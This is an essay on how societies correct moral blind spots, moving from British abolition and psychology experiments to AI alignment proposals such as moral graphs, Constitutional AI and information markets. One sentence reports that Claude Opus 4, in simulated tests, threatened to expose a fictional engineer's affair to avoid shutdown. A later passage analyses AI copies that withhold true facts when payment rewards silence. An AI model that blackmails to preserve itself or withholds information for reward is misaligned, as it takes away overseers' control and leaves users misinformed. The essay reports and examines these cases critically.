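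Brisbane eventually moved to Ohio, bought back people he had sold, and freed them. Very few slaveholders did the same. Anderson's explanation is that people who gain from a practice reason in its favour, even when they are sincere. They look harder for flaws in an argument that would ruin them than in one that would not, and the people who could correct them cannot safely do so. The American Methodists had the same problem as an organization. In 1784 they ordered their members to free the people they owned, but they suspended the rule within months because slaveholding members refused to accept it.

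The bias also spreads to people who gain nothing. The planter's neighbour passes Rawls's filter, but she learned her opinion of slavery from sermons and newspapers that slaveholders paid for.

### What the campaign added to the arguments

Philosophers and Quakers had been making good arguments against slavery for decades before the British campaign began in 1787. The campaigners added several things that better arguments could not have provided.

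Testimony was part of the British campaign against slavery. In 1787 Ottobah Cugoano, who had been enslaved as a boy, published the first major African contribution to the campaign, according to Recovered Histories' *Anti-Slavery Movement*. Olaudah Equiano's autobiography followed two years later. Thomas Clarkson questioned sailors in the slaving ports and collected handcuffs, leg irons and thumbscrews to show at public meetings. These objects were hard to reconcile with the accounts of the merchants' witnesses, who had told Parliament about music and dancing on board.

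Petitions let people without a vote take part. Recovered Histories counts more than 300 from England and 187 from Scotland, and in 1833 one petition had about 187,000 women's signatures. Because of the boycott of slave-grown sugar, households also faced the question of slavery whenever they made tea.

Enslaved people also resisted. At Christmas 1831, tens of thousands of them in Jamaica stopped work or rebelled, and after crushing the revolt the authorities executed more than 300. The revolt contradicted the planters' long-standing claim that their workers were content, and Parliament passed the Emancipation Act within two years. Resistance may have mattered less to the earlier ban on the slave trade. Animal Charity Evaluators gives it little space in a report on the causes of that ban, citing what it takes to be the consensus among historians.

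Anderson's case is stronger for the British public than for the planters. Many planters gave way to the pressure of revolts and boycotts without learning from it, taking their compensation and admitting no wrong. But most of the public had no estates to lose and had never been made to think about slavery, and pressure got the enslaved a hearing that polite appeals had not.

He could also object that Hannah is as biased as he is, since she has more to gain from abolition than he has to lose. He would be right about her interests, but everyone in the colony who could publish a book or sit in the assembly already shared the planter's interest, so hearing her adds a bias that partly cancels the existing one.

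### Trying out freedom

*Anti-Slavery after Emancipation* (2013), from the Voluntary Action History Society, recounts that the Emancipation Act required most enslaved people to go on working for their former owners as "apprentices", and that owners could still have them physically punished. In what is now Guyana, labourers who had expected to be free gathered in a churchyard and raised a flag, and the authorities hanged one of them, Damon.

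Many of the abolitionists who won the vote still had a blind spot. According to *Damon's Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery*, most British supporters of emancipation assumed that slavery had kept people from learning the value of wages and that someone would have to teach them to work hard. The Act outlawed strikes and go-slows and created vague offences of idleness. These supporters had listened to Equiano on whether slavery was wrong, but few had asked anyone like Damon what he would do with his freedom. In 1837 James Williams, a Jamaican apprentice, published an account of the floggings and the prison treadmill. The colonies ended apprenticeship in 1838, two years early.

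Whether free labour succeeded after emancipation depended on what people measured. Jamaica's sugar exports fell by about half because many freed people left the estates, bought small plots and grew food. In Barbados, planters owned nearly all the land, so freed people had little choice but to work for them, and sugar output rose. Someone who looked only at sugar would conclude that free labour had failed in Jamaica and succeeded in Barbados, even though freed people had gained more freedom in Jamaica.

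This is why Anderson thinks experiments in living correct moral bias more reliably when everyone they affect helps to design and interpret them. She compares Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, and argues that freed people changed how their societies understood freedom when they fought over the terms of their work. During the Civil War, Northern managers and freed people on the captured sea islands near Brisbane's old home both favoured free labour, but the managers wanted the freed people to grow cotton for wages, while the freed people wanted to grow corn and potatoes for themselves.

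The planter can also reject Anderson's rule about who should take part. But she needs to persuade only an onlooker, not him, that a trial of emancipation is suspect if only planters may judge it. Planters themselves would not let a rival merchant weigh their sugar, because he would have an interest in the result.

### Other explanations, and the movements that lost

Anderson means the case to generalize. She thinks societies should expect their moral errors to be worst where power is most one-sided, and should look to organized challenge from below to correct them. Moody-Adams, in *Making Space for Justice*, similarly treats social movements from abolition to Black Lives Matter as sources of moral inquiry that philosophers have neglected. But if Britain abolished slavery for some other reason, the case supports much less.

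In 1944 the historian Eric Williams argued that abolition came when the West Indian sugar economy was declining and British industrialists no longer needed it. Seymour Drescher answered in 1977 that the slave trade was thriving when Parliament banned it. Self-interest did help in smaller ways. In 1806 abolitionists got much of the trade stopped by presenting a partial ban as a way to hurt France in wartime. *Moral Capital*, by the historian Christopher Brown, stresses the loss of the American colonies, which left the British anxious to prove their virtue.

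Religious revival is a stronger rival explanation, since Quakers and evangelicals ran much of the antislavery campaign. But the American South had a revival too, and its evangelicals came to defend slavery from the pulpit. Brisbane's denomination split in 1845 because Southern Baptists insisted that a slaveholder could be a missionary. Similar beliefs led to opposite conclusions depending on who was in the congregation, which is roughly what Anderson's theory predicts.

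The selection problem is harder to answer. Movements that won all used testimony and petitions, but studying only those movements doesn't show how often such methods fail. Brown told the podcast 80,000 Hours that slaves attacked slavery in many civilizations and critics sometimes questioned it, but lasting and successful moral advocacy against it began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. There were many potential witnesses, since well over three quarters of the world's people were in slavery or forced labour in 1800, according to a lecture published by History Reclaimed. If hearing the excluded were enough, abolition should have happened many times, although in most of those places hardly anyone in power was listening.

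In February 1794 the French Convention seated deputies from Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, including the formerly enslaved Jean-Baptiste Belley. The next day, after listening to them, it abolished slavery in the French colonies. Hearing the deputies was not the only cause, because French officials in Saint-Domingue had already freed people to recruit them as soldiers. Napoleon restored slavery in 1802.

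Protest can also push a society the wrong way. In 1753 Parliament allowed Jews to become naturalized British subjects, then repealed the law within the year after a furious public campaign. Anderson can treat this campaign differently, because the protesters were trying to keep a small minority out and the Jews who would have gained had almost no say. The distinction is reasonable, but it means that organized protest is a sign of learning only if the people harmed by the practice are among those heard.

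### Asking and imagining

No one can observe how British history would have gone without Equiano, but psychologists can test whether people understand others better after hearing from them or after trying to imagine their point of view.

*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 24 experiments on whether imagining yourself in another person's place helps you understand them. The tasks ranged from reading faces to spotting lies to guessing a spouse's favourite activities, and there was no consistent gain in accuracy. If anything, imagining made people slightly less accurate. It made them less inclined to assume that others were like themselves, but their new assumptions were no more accurate. When the tests were described to 336 people, 68 percent predicted that those who put themselves in the other person's place would do better.

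The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking about it. In each of 104 couples, one member predicted the other's answers to 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about either half or all of the statements. A control group did whatever they thought best.

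| What the predictor did | Average error, in points | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they had right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever seemed best | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half (two groups) | 1.15 and 1.21 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

People who imagined their partner's life did little better than random guessing, which would get about 2.9 of the 20 statements exactly right. They believed they had got more than 13. The couples had been together for ten years on average, which should have made imagining easy. Those who asked their partner about half of the statements improved only on that half.

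Unsurprisingly, people predict answers better after hearing them. The more troubling result is that their confidence was much the same in every group, so they could not tell the difference. The neighbour could spend an evening imagining Hannah's life and be just as sure that she understood it as if she had asked Hannah.

### Ten minutes on the doorstep

Understanding someone is very different from changing one's mind about how to treat them. The best evidence on such changes of mind comes from door-to-door canvassing in the United States. In 2015 *Science* retracted a celebrated article on canvassing about same-sex marriage because its data could not be trusted. Broockman and Kalla (2016) then tested a related method properly, with volunteers in Miami who were trying to reduce prejudice against transgender people.

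Canvassers spoke at the door with 501 voters who had already joined what looked like an unrelated opinion survey. The voters were randomly assigned a conversation about either transgender people or recycling. In the conversations about transgender people, which lasted about ten minutes, canvassers asked voters for their views, showed a video with arguments on both sides, and invited them to talk about a time when others had judged them for being different. Afterwards these voters rated transgender people about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale of warmth, a bigger shift than Americans had made towards gay people between 1998 and 2012. They were still more accepting three months later. Support for a law against discrimination also rose once the survey explained what "transgender" meant, and the difference remained after voters saw a hostile advertisement.

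Later trials found smaller effects. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, report three, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. In the first, about unauthorized immigrants, some voters heard arguments and corrections of common mistakes, while others also exchanged stories with a canvasser who listened without judging them. The arguments alone had no detectable effect. With the stories, voters' attitudes became more inclusive by 0.08 standard deviations on average, enough to move a person in the middle of a group of 100 up about three places. The change lasted at least four months. The share of inclusive policies that voters strongly supported rose from 29 to 33 percent. Some of these voters ended the conversation almost at once, and among those who had it, the estimated effect was 50 percent larger.

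Voters could change their minds without meeting a member of the group. Canvassers who were not immigrants also changed minds, and in the second trial canvassers only had to show and discuss a video of a transgender woman describing how a restaurant manager tried to send her to the men's room. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) removed parts of the conversation one by one. They found that hearing about the experiences of people in the group was enough, and that leaving out the prompts to think of a similar experience of one's own did not weaken the effect.

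So a story can move people even when the person who lived it is absent, as Equiano's book did. But these trials measure movement in a direction the canvassers chose beforehand, and a skilled canvasser with a sympathetic story about a ruined planter might also move people. Most of the voters had also received compassion themselves and valued it. None of them is known to have held, as a basic value, that only their own kind deserves compassion.

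### Arguing from the other side

Imagining an opponent can even hinder persuasion. Catapano, Tormala and Rucker (2019), in *Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion*, asked people to think of reasons for a view they opposed, which fairly reliably softens an opinion. Half of them did this while vividly imagining the life of someone who held that view. In the first experiment, 484 Reddit users considered universal health care, and the imagined opponent was a 22-year-old man from Ohio with the opposite politics.

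Kellogg Insight's *How (Not) to Change Someone's Mind* (2019) reports that people who thought of reasons for the opposing view moved 1.52 points towards it on a 100-point scale, while those who also imagined an opponent from Ohio moved 0.39. In a later experiment on universal basic income, the figures were 5.51 and 1.72. People sometimes cite this research as showing that imagining an opponent makes views more extreme, but it only made participants move less. Catapano told the Association for Psychological Science that these participants wrote good arguments, but ones that appealed to the opponent's values rather than their own. When participants imagined an opponent who shared their politics, they moved much further than people who had imagined nobody.

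If the neighbour thinks of Hannah as a different kind of person, putting herself in Hannah's place may only remind her of the difference. She might do better to ask what her own religion says against slavery.

### An imaginary Hannah

Idealized reflection often includes imagined or modelled outsiders. Whether they can substitute for real ones depends on what they are built from. The neighbour thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a mother still grieves five years after her child is sold. If she imagines a hundred conversations with such a mother and stays true to that belief, the mother will be grieving in about twenty of them. Her estimate will not have changed, but she will feel she has consulted someone. One honest conversation with Hannah could change the estimate.

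Imagining Hannah can still help the neighbour apply what she already knows. She knows how she would feel if somebody sold her own son, and an imagined Hannah might make her think of it. That would correct a failure to connect two beliefs. She would not learn from it that Hannah can read, or that Hannah regards the planter's Christmas presents as an insult, because those facts are nowhere in the neighbour's mind.

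CEV avoids the problem in theory, because its AI would extrapolate from Hannah herself. Anyone who had to reconstruct her from the colony's documents would rely on inventories, sale notices and advertisements for runaways, nearly all written by people who owned slaves. The result might be a very detailed account of who they thought she was. The real Hannah could say that the account was wrong, or stop work until somebody listened.

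### Speaking for those who cannot

Nobody can consult people who do not exist yet, so their representatives have to imagine their views. In Japan, the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues have people play the part of a future generation. In one laboratory game, groups of three could take a larger payment that left less for the next group. When one member was assigned to speak for later groups, 60 percent of groups chose the sustainable option, compared with 28 percent of groups without such a member. In the town of Yahaba, residents who spoke as inhabitants of 2060 proposed more demanding long-term plans than residents who spoke for themselves.

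The reduction in selfishness is impressive, but these results do not show that the players knew what the people of 2060 would want. Eyal and colleagues found that reducing selfishness need not reduce mistakes about what others want. If everyone in Yahaba shared a blind spot, their imaginary descendants would share it too.

Such representatives also depend on the people they are meant to restrain. Israel's parliament set up a commission for future generations in 2001 and let it lapse in 2006. Hungary created an independent ombudsman for future generations in 2008 and merged the office into a general one a few years later. The canton of Zurich employed a lawyer for animals, Antoine Goetschel, who represented a pike that an angler had taken ten minutes to land. He lost, and in 2010 Swiss voters rejected a proposal to give every canton such a lawyer by about 70 to 30. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly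 on Biodiversity Loss, with 99 randomly chosen members, recommended in 2023 that the constitution should recognize rights of nature, but its recommendations were not binding. The members had heard from ecologists and farmers, and nobody ran a second assembly without that testimony for comparison.

Researchers can find out some of what animals want, which they can't do with future people. In 1965 a British government committee on farm animals objected to the fine hexagonal wire on the floors of some hens' cages, thinking that a heavier mesh would be kinder to their feet. When researchers later let hens choose, the hens preferred the fine wire, but they could choose only between cage floors. The biologist Marian Dawkins then offered hens a cage or an outdoor run. Those that had always lived in cages tended to choose the cage at first, but came to prefer the run after trying it a few times.

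## Procedures that have AI systems do the reflecting

Dawkins could find out what hens preferred only by letting them try the options. People can also explain their preferences, and a language model can now interview thousands of them, compare their answers and draft arguments for them to consider. Several proposals use this ability for a modest version of what CEV would have a superintelligence do. They all start from somebody's present values. Which errors they can correct depends on whose values those are and at which step they enter.

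### A map of which values people think wiser

Averaging a population's values throws away whatever some of its members have learned. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, made this objection and proposed *Moral Graph Elicitation*, which tries to record the learning:

1. Each participant picks a question that somebody might ask a chatbot. In one of them, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do.
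2. GPT-4 interviews the participant about what a good answer would pay attention to. If he offers a slogan, it may ask about a real choice he made and what he attended to then. It turns his replies into a *values card*, a short list of things to look for, which he can edit.
3. GPT-4 finds cards that might be better and worse versions of the same concern, and writes a story about an imaginary person who moves from one to the other. Participants say whether that person became wiser.
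4. If most of them say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second on a map called a *moral graph*. They then rank the values with PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by the links between them.

By their definition, one value is wiser than another if it clarifies what mattered about the other or balances it against further concerns, so that a person who adopts the wiser value no longer needs the other.

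The researchers tried this on 500 people who matched the US population in age, sex and politics, using three deliberately divisive questions. The resulting map had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop of arrows. Afterwards, 89 percent of participants thought their own value had a fair place on the map. The most common value among women who had considered an abortion was "Informed Autonomy". It rose in the ranking as more people took part, although it fell slightly in a count of direct votes.

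That is a promising sign that the method can pick up experience without anyone appointing experts, though it concerns one value on one question. The agreement about wisdom is harder to interpret, because GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Adding a second story for each pair, with the change reversed, would show how much of the agreement came from the way the stories were written.

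### A moral graph of the planter's colony

Suppose the colony tries this method in 1800, with a chatbot and 500 free participants who all accept slavery. One question is "My cook has run away twice. What should I do with her?"

The question itself contains the blind spot, because it assumes that the cook has an owner. The organisers could have included a question from the cook, such as "My owner has sold my daughter. May I run away?" But they share the blind spot, so it may not occur to them that she would have questions.

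The interview is the best chance of catching it. If the planter says that runaways must be whipped, the chatbot asks about a time he had to decide whether to whip one, and what he noticed. He may remember his twinge and end up with a card about keeping mothers and children together. The neighbour, who feels no twinge, will end up with a card about patience and good order.

The stories can connect these cards but can't add new ones. Even if the chatbot was trained on every abolitionist pamphlet in London, it writes stories only about submitted values, and nobody has submitted the value that no one may own the cook. Most participants then vote that patience is wiser than whipping, and that keeping families together is wiser than patience. The recommendation drawn from the map is therefore to be a merciful owner, and nearly everyone thinks the result is fair.

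If the organisers also recruit Hannah, whose card is about asking whether the cook ever agreed to be there, the ranking could help her. In a simplified version of PageRank, each value starts with one point and passes its whole score along its arrow to the next value. Whipping has 1 point, patience 2, keeping families together 3, and Hannah's value 4, so hers ranks first. This can happen even though few colonists would have preferred her value to whipping if asked directly, because each participant judges only three stories and so has to accept only a step or two of the chain.

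The last arrow still needs a majority, however. If 10 of the 500 participants are enslaved and everyone judges that story, 241 free colonists must also say yes. Otherwise, Hannah's value stays at 1 point with no arrow leading to it. It remains on the map, and anyone who inspects the map can trace it to the original interview. An inspector from outside the colony might wonder why the enslaved participants all gave a value that nobody else thought wise.

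Klingefjord and colleagues accept that their method cannot go beyond what some human has already learned. They hope that a superintelligent AI could later add values and arrows for people to check. In the colony, the AI might add the value that nobody may own another person, and the people checking its work would reject it as a mistake.

### Training as reflective equilibrium

*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) argues that companies that train language models already do something like wide reflective equilibrium. In this comparison, the text a model learns from corresponds to people's initial judgments, and raters' preferences among its answers correspond to considered judgments. The model's learned habits correspond to principles, and ethical theories, laws and the company's written rules correspond to background theories. When testers find bad behaviour, the developers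 adjust something and try again.

Starting values enter at nearly every stage, through the people who write the training text, rate the answers and write the rules. In 1800 most of the colony's text would come from people who owned slaves or lived among them, and raters from the same society would approve of the views in it.

In *Constitutional AI*, a method from Anthropic, a model criticizes and revises its own answers using a written list of principles. Brophy's main complaint, made in 2025, is that this mostly adjusts the answers to fit the principles. He says the list stays fixed even if a troubling case counts against one of the principles. He suggests scoring how often a model's judgments conflict with its principles and having people review the principles when conflicts persist. He also stresses that the designers do the reflecting, since the model has no convictions to revise.

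Letting cases overturn principles would be an improvement, but both the testing and the scoring depend on someone noticing a problem. In Anthropic's simulated tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened to expose a fictional engineer's affair to stop him from shutting it down, and the testers immediately recognized this as wrong. If a model built in a slaveholding colony helped a planter write an advertisement for a runaway slave, its testers would record a useful answer. The model would also get an excellent conflict score, because its principles and judgments would agree.

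To deal with biased inputs, Brophy would draw on psychology, studies of other cultures and the views of marginalized communities. Consulting those communities would probably help Hannah most, as long as their objections could change the principles. He also suggests having models with different moral theories debate each other, which resembles a moral parliament and has the same weakness if none of the theories objects to slavery.

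*The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium*, an essay on the same idea, recommends that the people who train AI systems work out a more coherent version of their own morality and pass that on. It predicts that many different AIs, each with its trainer's outlook, will keep watch on one another. A planter and an abolitionist who each trained an AI could learn something from this arrangement, but if a hundred planters each trained one, the AIs would all give them much the same advice.

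### Paying for what you would want to know

A person who asks an AI for information can't easily judge what she is missing. In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) try to solve this by designing payments so that an AI earns most by telling her whatever would lead her to the choice she would make if she knew everything the AI knows. They call this choice her extrapolated volition.

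Paying for whatever information seems useful on inspection doesn't work, because a seller can earn more by leaving out a relevant fact. Suppose the neighbour thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a newly freed family's farm will fail. A seller knows that two such farms nearby have failed, which would raise her estimate to 40 percent. He also knows that both failed in the same flood, which would lower it to 20 percent. Under a standard scoring rule, the apparent value of his information is the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. He therefore earns log 4 if he leaves out the flood, twice the log 2 he earns if he mentions it.

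In Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's protocol, the buyer's AI examines each offer. Before deciding, it can buy information about the offer, then information about that information, down to a fixed depth. This lets someone make money by selling the neighbour the fact about the flood. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also propose a related scheme for training an AI, in which successive copies of it add information and each copy is rewarded for how valuable its contribution turns out to be, given everything added later.

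The buyer's starting values are a fixed list of payoffs, and none of this information changes them. Information has value only if it leads her to a better choice by those payoffs. If the planter's payoffs count only the welfare of his own kind, a warning about blight in the cane might be worth a great deal to him. Hannah's account of her daughter's birthdays would be worth nothing because it wouldn't change any of his choices, and an AI with this incentive would have no reason to pass it on.

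Even a purely factual error can persist under the training scheme. Suppose the planter would do slightly better, by his own payoffs, if he freed everyone and paid wages. One copy of the AI could tell him about an estate that prospered after making this change. A second copy could easily reply that this estate had the best soil on the island. To answer that, the first copy would need a survey of ordinary estates, which would cost 100 units, while the better choice is worth only 1. The first copy foresees the reply and says nothing, so the planter keeps his old view.

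Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an abstract version of this case as a counterexample to their own scheme. They hope to prove that the harm can never exceed some measure of how hard it is to defend the truth. That guarantee would be useful where evidence is plentiful, but less useful to Hannah, because nobody in the colony has been collecting evidence on her behalf and her claims would be harder to defend than the planter's.

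### Same dilemma, different verdict

These procedures rely on language models to interview people, write stories, rate answers or inspect evidence. If a model's moral judgments depend on wording, the arbitrary effects of that wording enter the result along with everybody's values.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested this on 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models judged whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault, or gave no verdict. Another model rewrote the dilemmas in eleven ways that kept the central conflict, which produced 129,156 further judgments. The researchers also changed the instructions, for example by asking for an explanation before the verdict. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed.

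| What changed | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5-72B | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (disagreement across three runs) | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| An added remark about who was to blame | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the telling | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
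| Explanation first, then verdict | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% | 22.8% |
| Free advice instead of a set verdict | 47% | 53% | 51% | 69% | 55% |

The models mostly ignored trivial edits, but retelling the same quarrel in the third person, or in a more neutral first person, changed about a quarter of the verdicts. The last row probably overstates the effect, since another model had to sort free-form advice into one of the five verdicts. When two people sorted a sample of the advice, they agreed only 66 percent of the time.

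Longer reasoning did not solve the problem. Four models built to reason at length before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts when the instructions changed. Similarly, the philosophers who thought twice as long were just as sensitive to order. The models gave the same verdict under every set of instructions in only 38 percent of the cases where they always double-checked themselves, compared with 76 percent of the cases where they never did. Hard cases probably prompt more checking, so this doesn't mean that checking makes verdicts less consistent.

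Newer models, which may be steadier, have since replaced all of these. The changes were also concentrated in unclear cases. A model's verdict changed 54 percent of the time when it had originally blamed nobody, but only 9 percent of the time when it had blamed only the other party. More worryingly, Zhang (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, found that adding one of 60 emotional pictures or stories unrelated to the question could shift models' judgments by more than 30 percent, even in unambiguous scenarios.

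Researchers already treat order as a source of error. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) presents every pair of wrongs in both orders because models are known to favour certain positions, and it calls it unsettled whether these effects are larger in models than in people. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) uses 640 choices between two groups of people and varies whether the model gives its reasons before or after deciding.

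Reversing a pair tests for something much smaller than what happened to Catherine, whose first year shaped how she judged the second. A closer test would give a model the same fifty arguments in many orders, have it rewrite its principles after each argument, and compare the final principles across orders. Experimenters could repeat this thousands of times with a model, but not with Catherine.

### When self-criticism settles down

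Models tend to settle when they criticize themselves repeatedly. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) instructed models to improve their answers over several rounds, and the models' performance levelled off. They propose that the repeated instruction activates moral concepts inside the model, which make it less uncertain and then stabilize. If so, the model settles partly because it keeps receiving the same instruction, much as a colonist might settle after hearing the same sermon every Sunday.

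In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), six models rewrote their own prompts, the standing instructions that guide their behaviour, in nine runs each. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in at least five of every model's runs. So did helpfulness, except with GPT-4o, where it appeared in only four. No model developed a value that favoured deception, manipulation, gaining power or doing harm.

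This is good news about the models, since repeated self-revision could have made them worse, but it is weaker evidence that reflection corrects errors. Brophy notes that developers have mostly aimed for models that are helpful, harmless and honest, so a model that ends up valuing honesty may only have kept a value from its training. Agreement between models is also weak evidence, because they are trained on largely the same text by developers with similar aims.

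To find out whether reflection removes a bad starting value, an experimenter has to train a model to hold one. She could train two models to hold that a certain group's interests count for nothing, and give only the first model other principles that contradict this. Both would then revise their principles for hundreds of rounds. Critics of reflective equilibrium would expect the first model to improve and the second to become more consistent without improving. The experimenter could then repeat the experiment with testimony from the group and see whether the second model changes.

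Slavery would be a poor choice for the test because a language model trained on text about abolition might give the right answer from memory without reasoning its way there. The experimenter could use a model trained on nothing written after 1800, but it would be much less capable because so little text is available. She could instead choose an error that people today have not yet recognized, but then she could not check the answers.

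### An adviser with or without an anchor

An AI system could help one person at a time to reflect, instead of deciding what an AI should value. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, imagines a personal adviser that builds one model of its user as she is and another of the person she would like to be. It gives the advice most likely to bring the two closer together.

People's ideas of who they want to be change, though. The adviser can "drop anchor" and hold the user to the values she began with, or "chase the horizon" and adjust to her current values. Lang calls the difficulty of choosing between these policies the *Anchoring Problem*.

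Suppose the planter's neighbour tells her adviser that she wants to be a charitable, orderly Christian. A year later she talks to Hannah and begins to doubt slavery. An adviser anchored to her earlier values may treat her doubts as a lapse and remind her of the reasons she gave a year ago, which would repeat her original error. An adviser that follows her changing views will support her doubts, but if a rumour of revolt frightens her the next month, it will also help her argue for harsher patrols.

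An adviser that follows its user's wishes also influences them. Suppose its phrasing moves her one point a month along Catherine's scale, and it then treats each new position as her own wish. She will go from 0 to 10, the end of the scale, in ten months, although the adviser won't appear to be steering her in any single month.

Giving each adviser a fixed creed would avoid the drift, but people would then have to choose a creed. Lang points out that nobody has much reason to pick an adviser whose values she doesn't already partly share, so the planter would pick one that agrees with his favourite sermons. Lang also doubts that an adviser could stay neutral by only asking questions, since something has to determine which questions it asks.

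His solution is an adviser that reasons with its user. It should point out where her stated values, hopes and behaviour don't match, ask whether she is changing her mind or just losing her nerve, and leave the decision to her. The experiment on Reddit dilemmas suggests that present models would need some pushing to do this. They blamed only the narrator in 38 percent of cases when they had to give a verdict first, but in only 9 percent when they could reply freely.

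Even an adviser that pointed out mismatches would find none in a planter whose values, hopes and behaviour all agree. Lang adds that the adviser shouldn't accept a radical change of direction without an equally radical justification, such as an experience that transforms the user. This would protect the neighbour from a passing demagogue, but it could also make the adviser slow to accept her turn against slavery if she had only read a good argument. An afternoon in the planter's kitchen with Hannah might count as a transforming experience, but an adviser that knew only the neighbour's diaries and ambitions would have little reason to suggest it.
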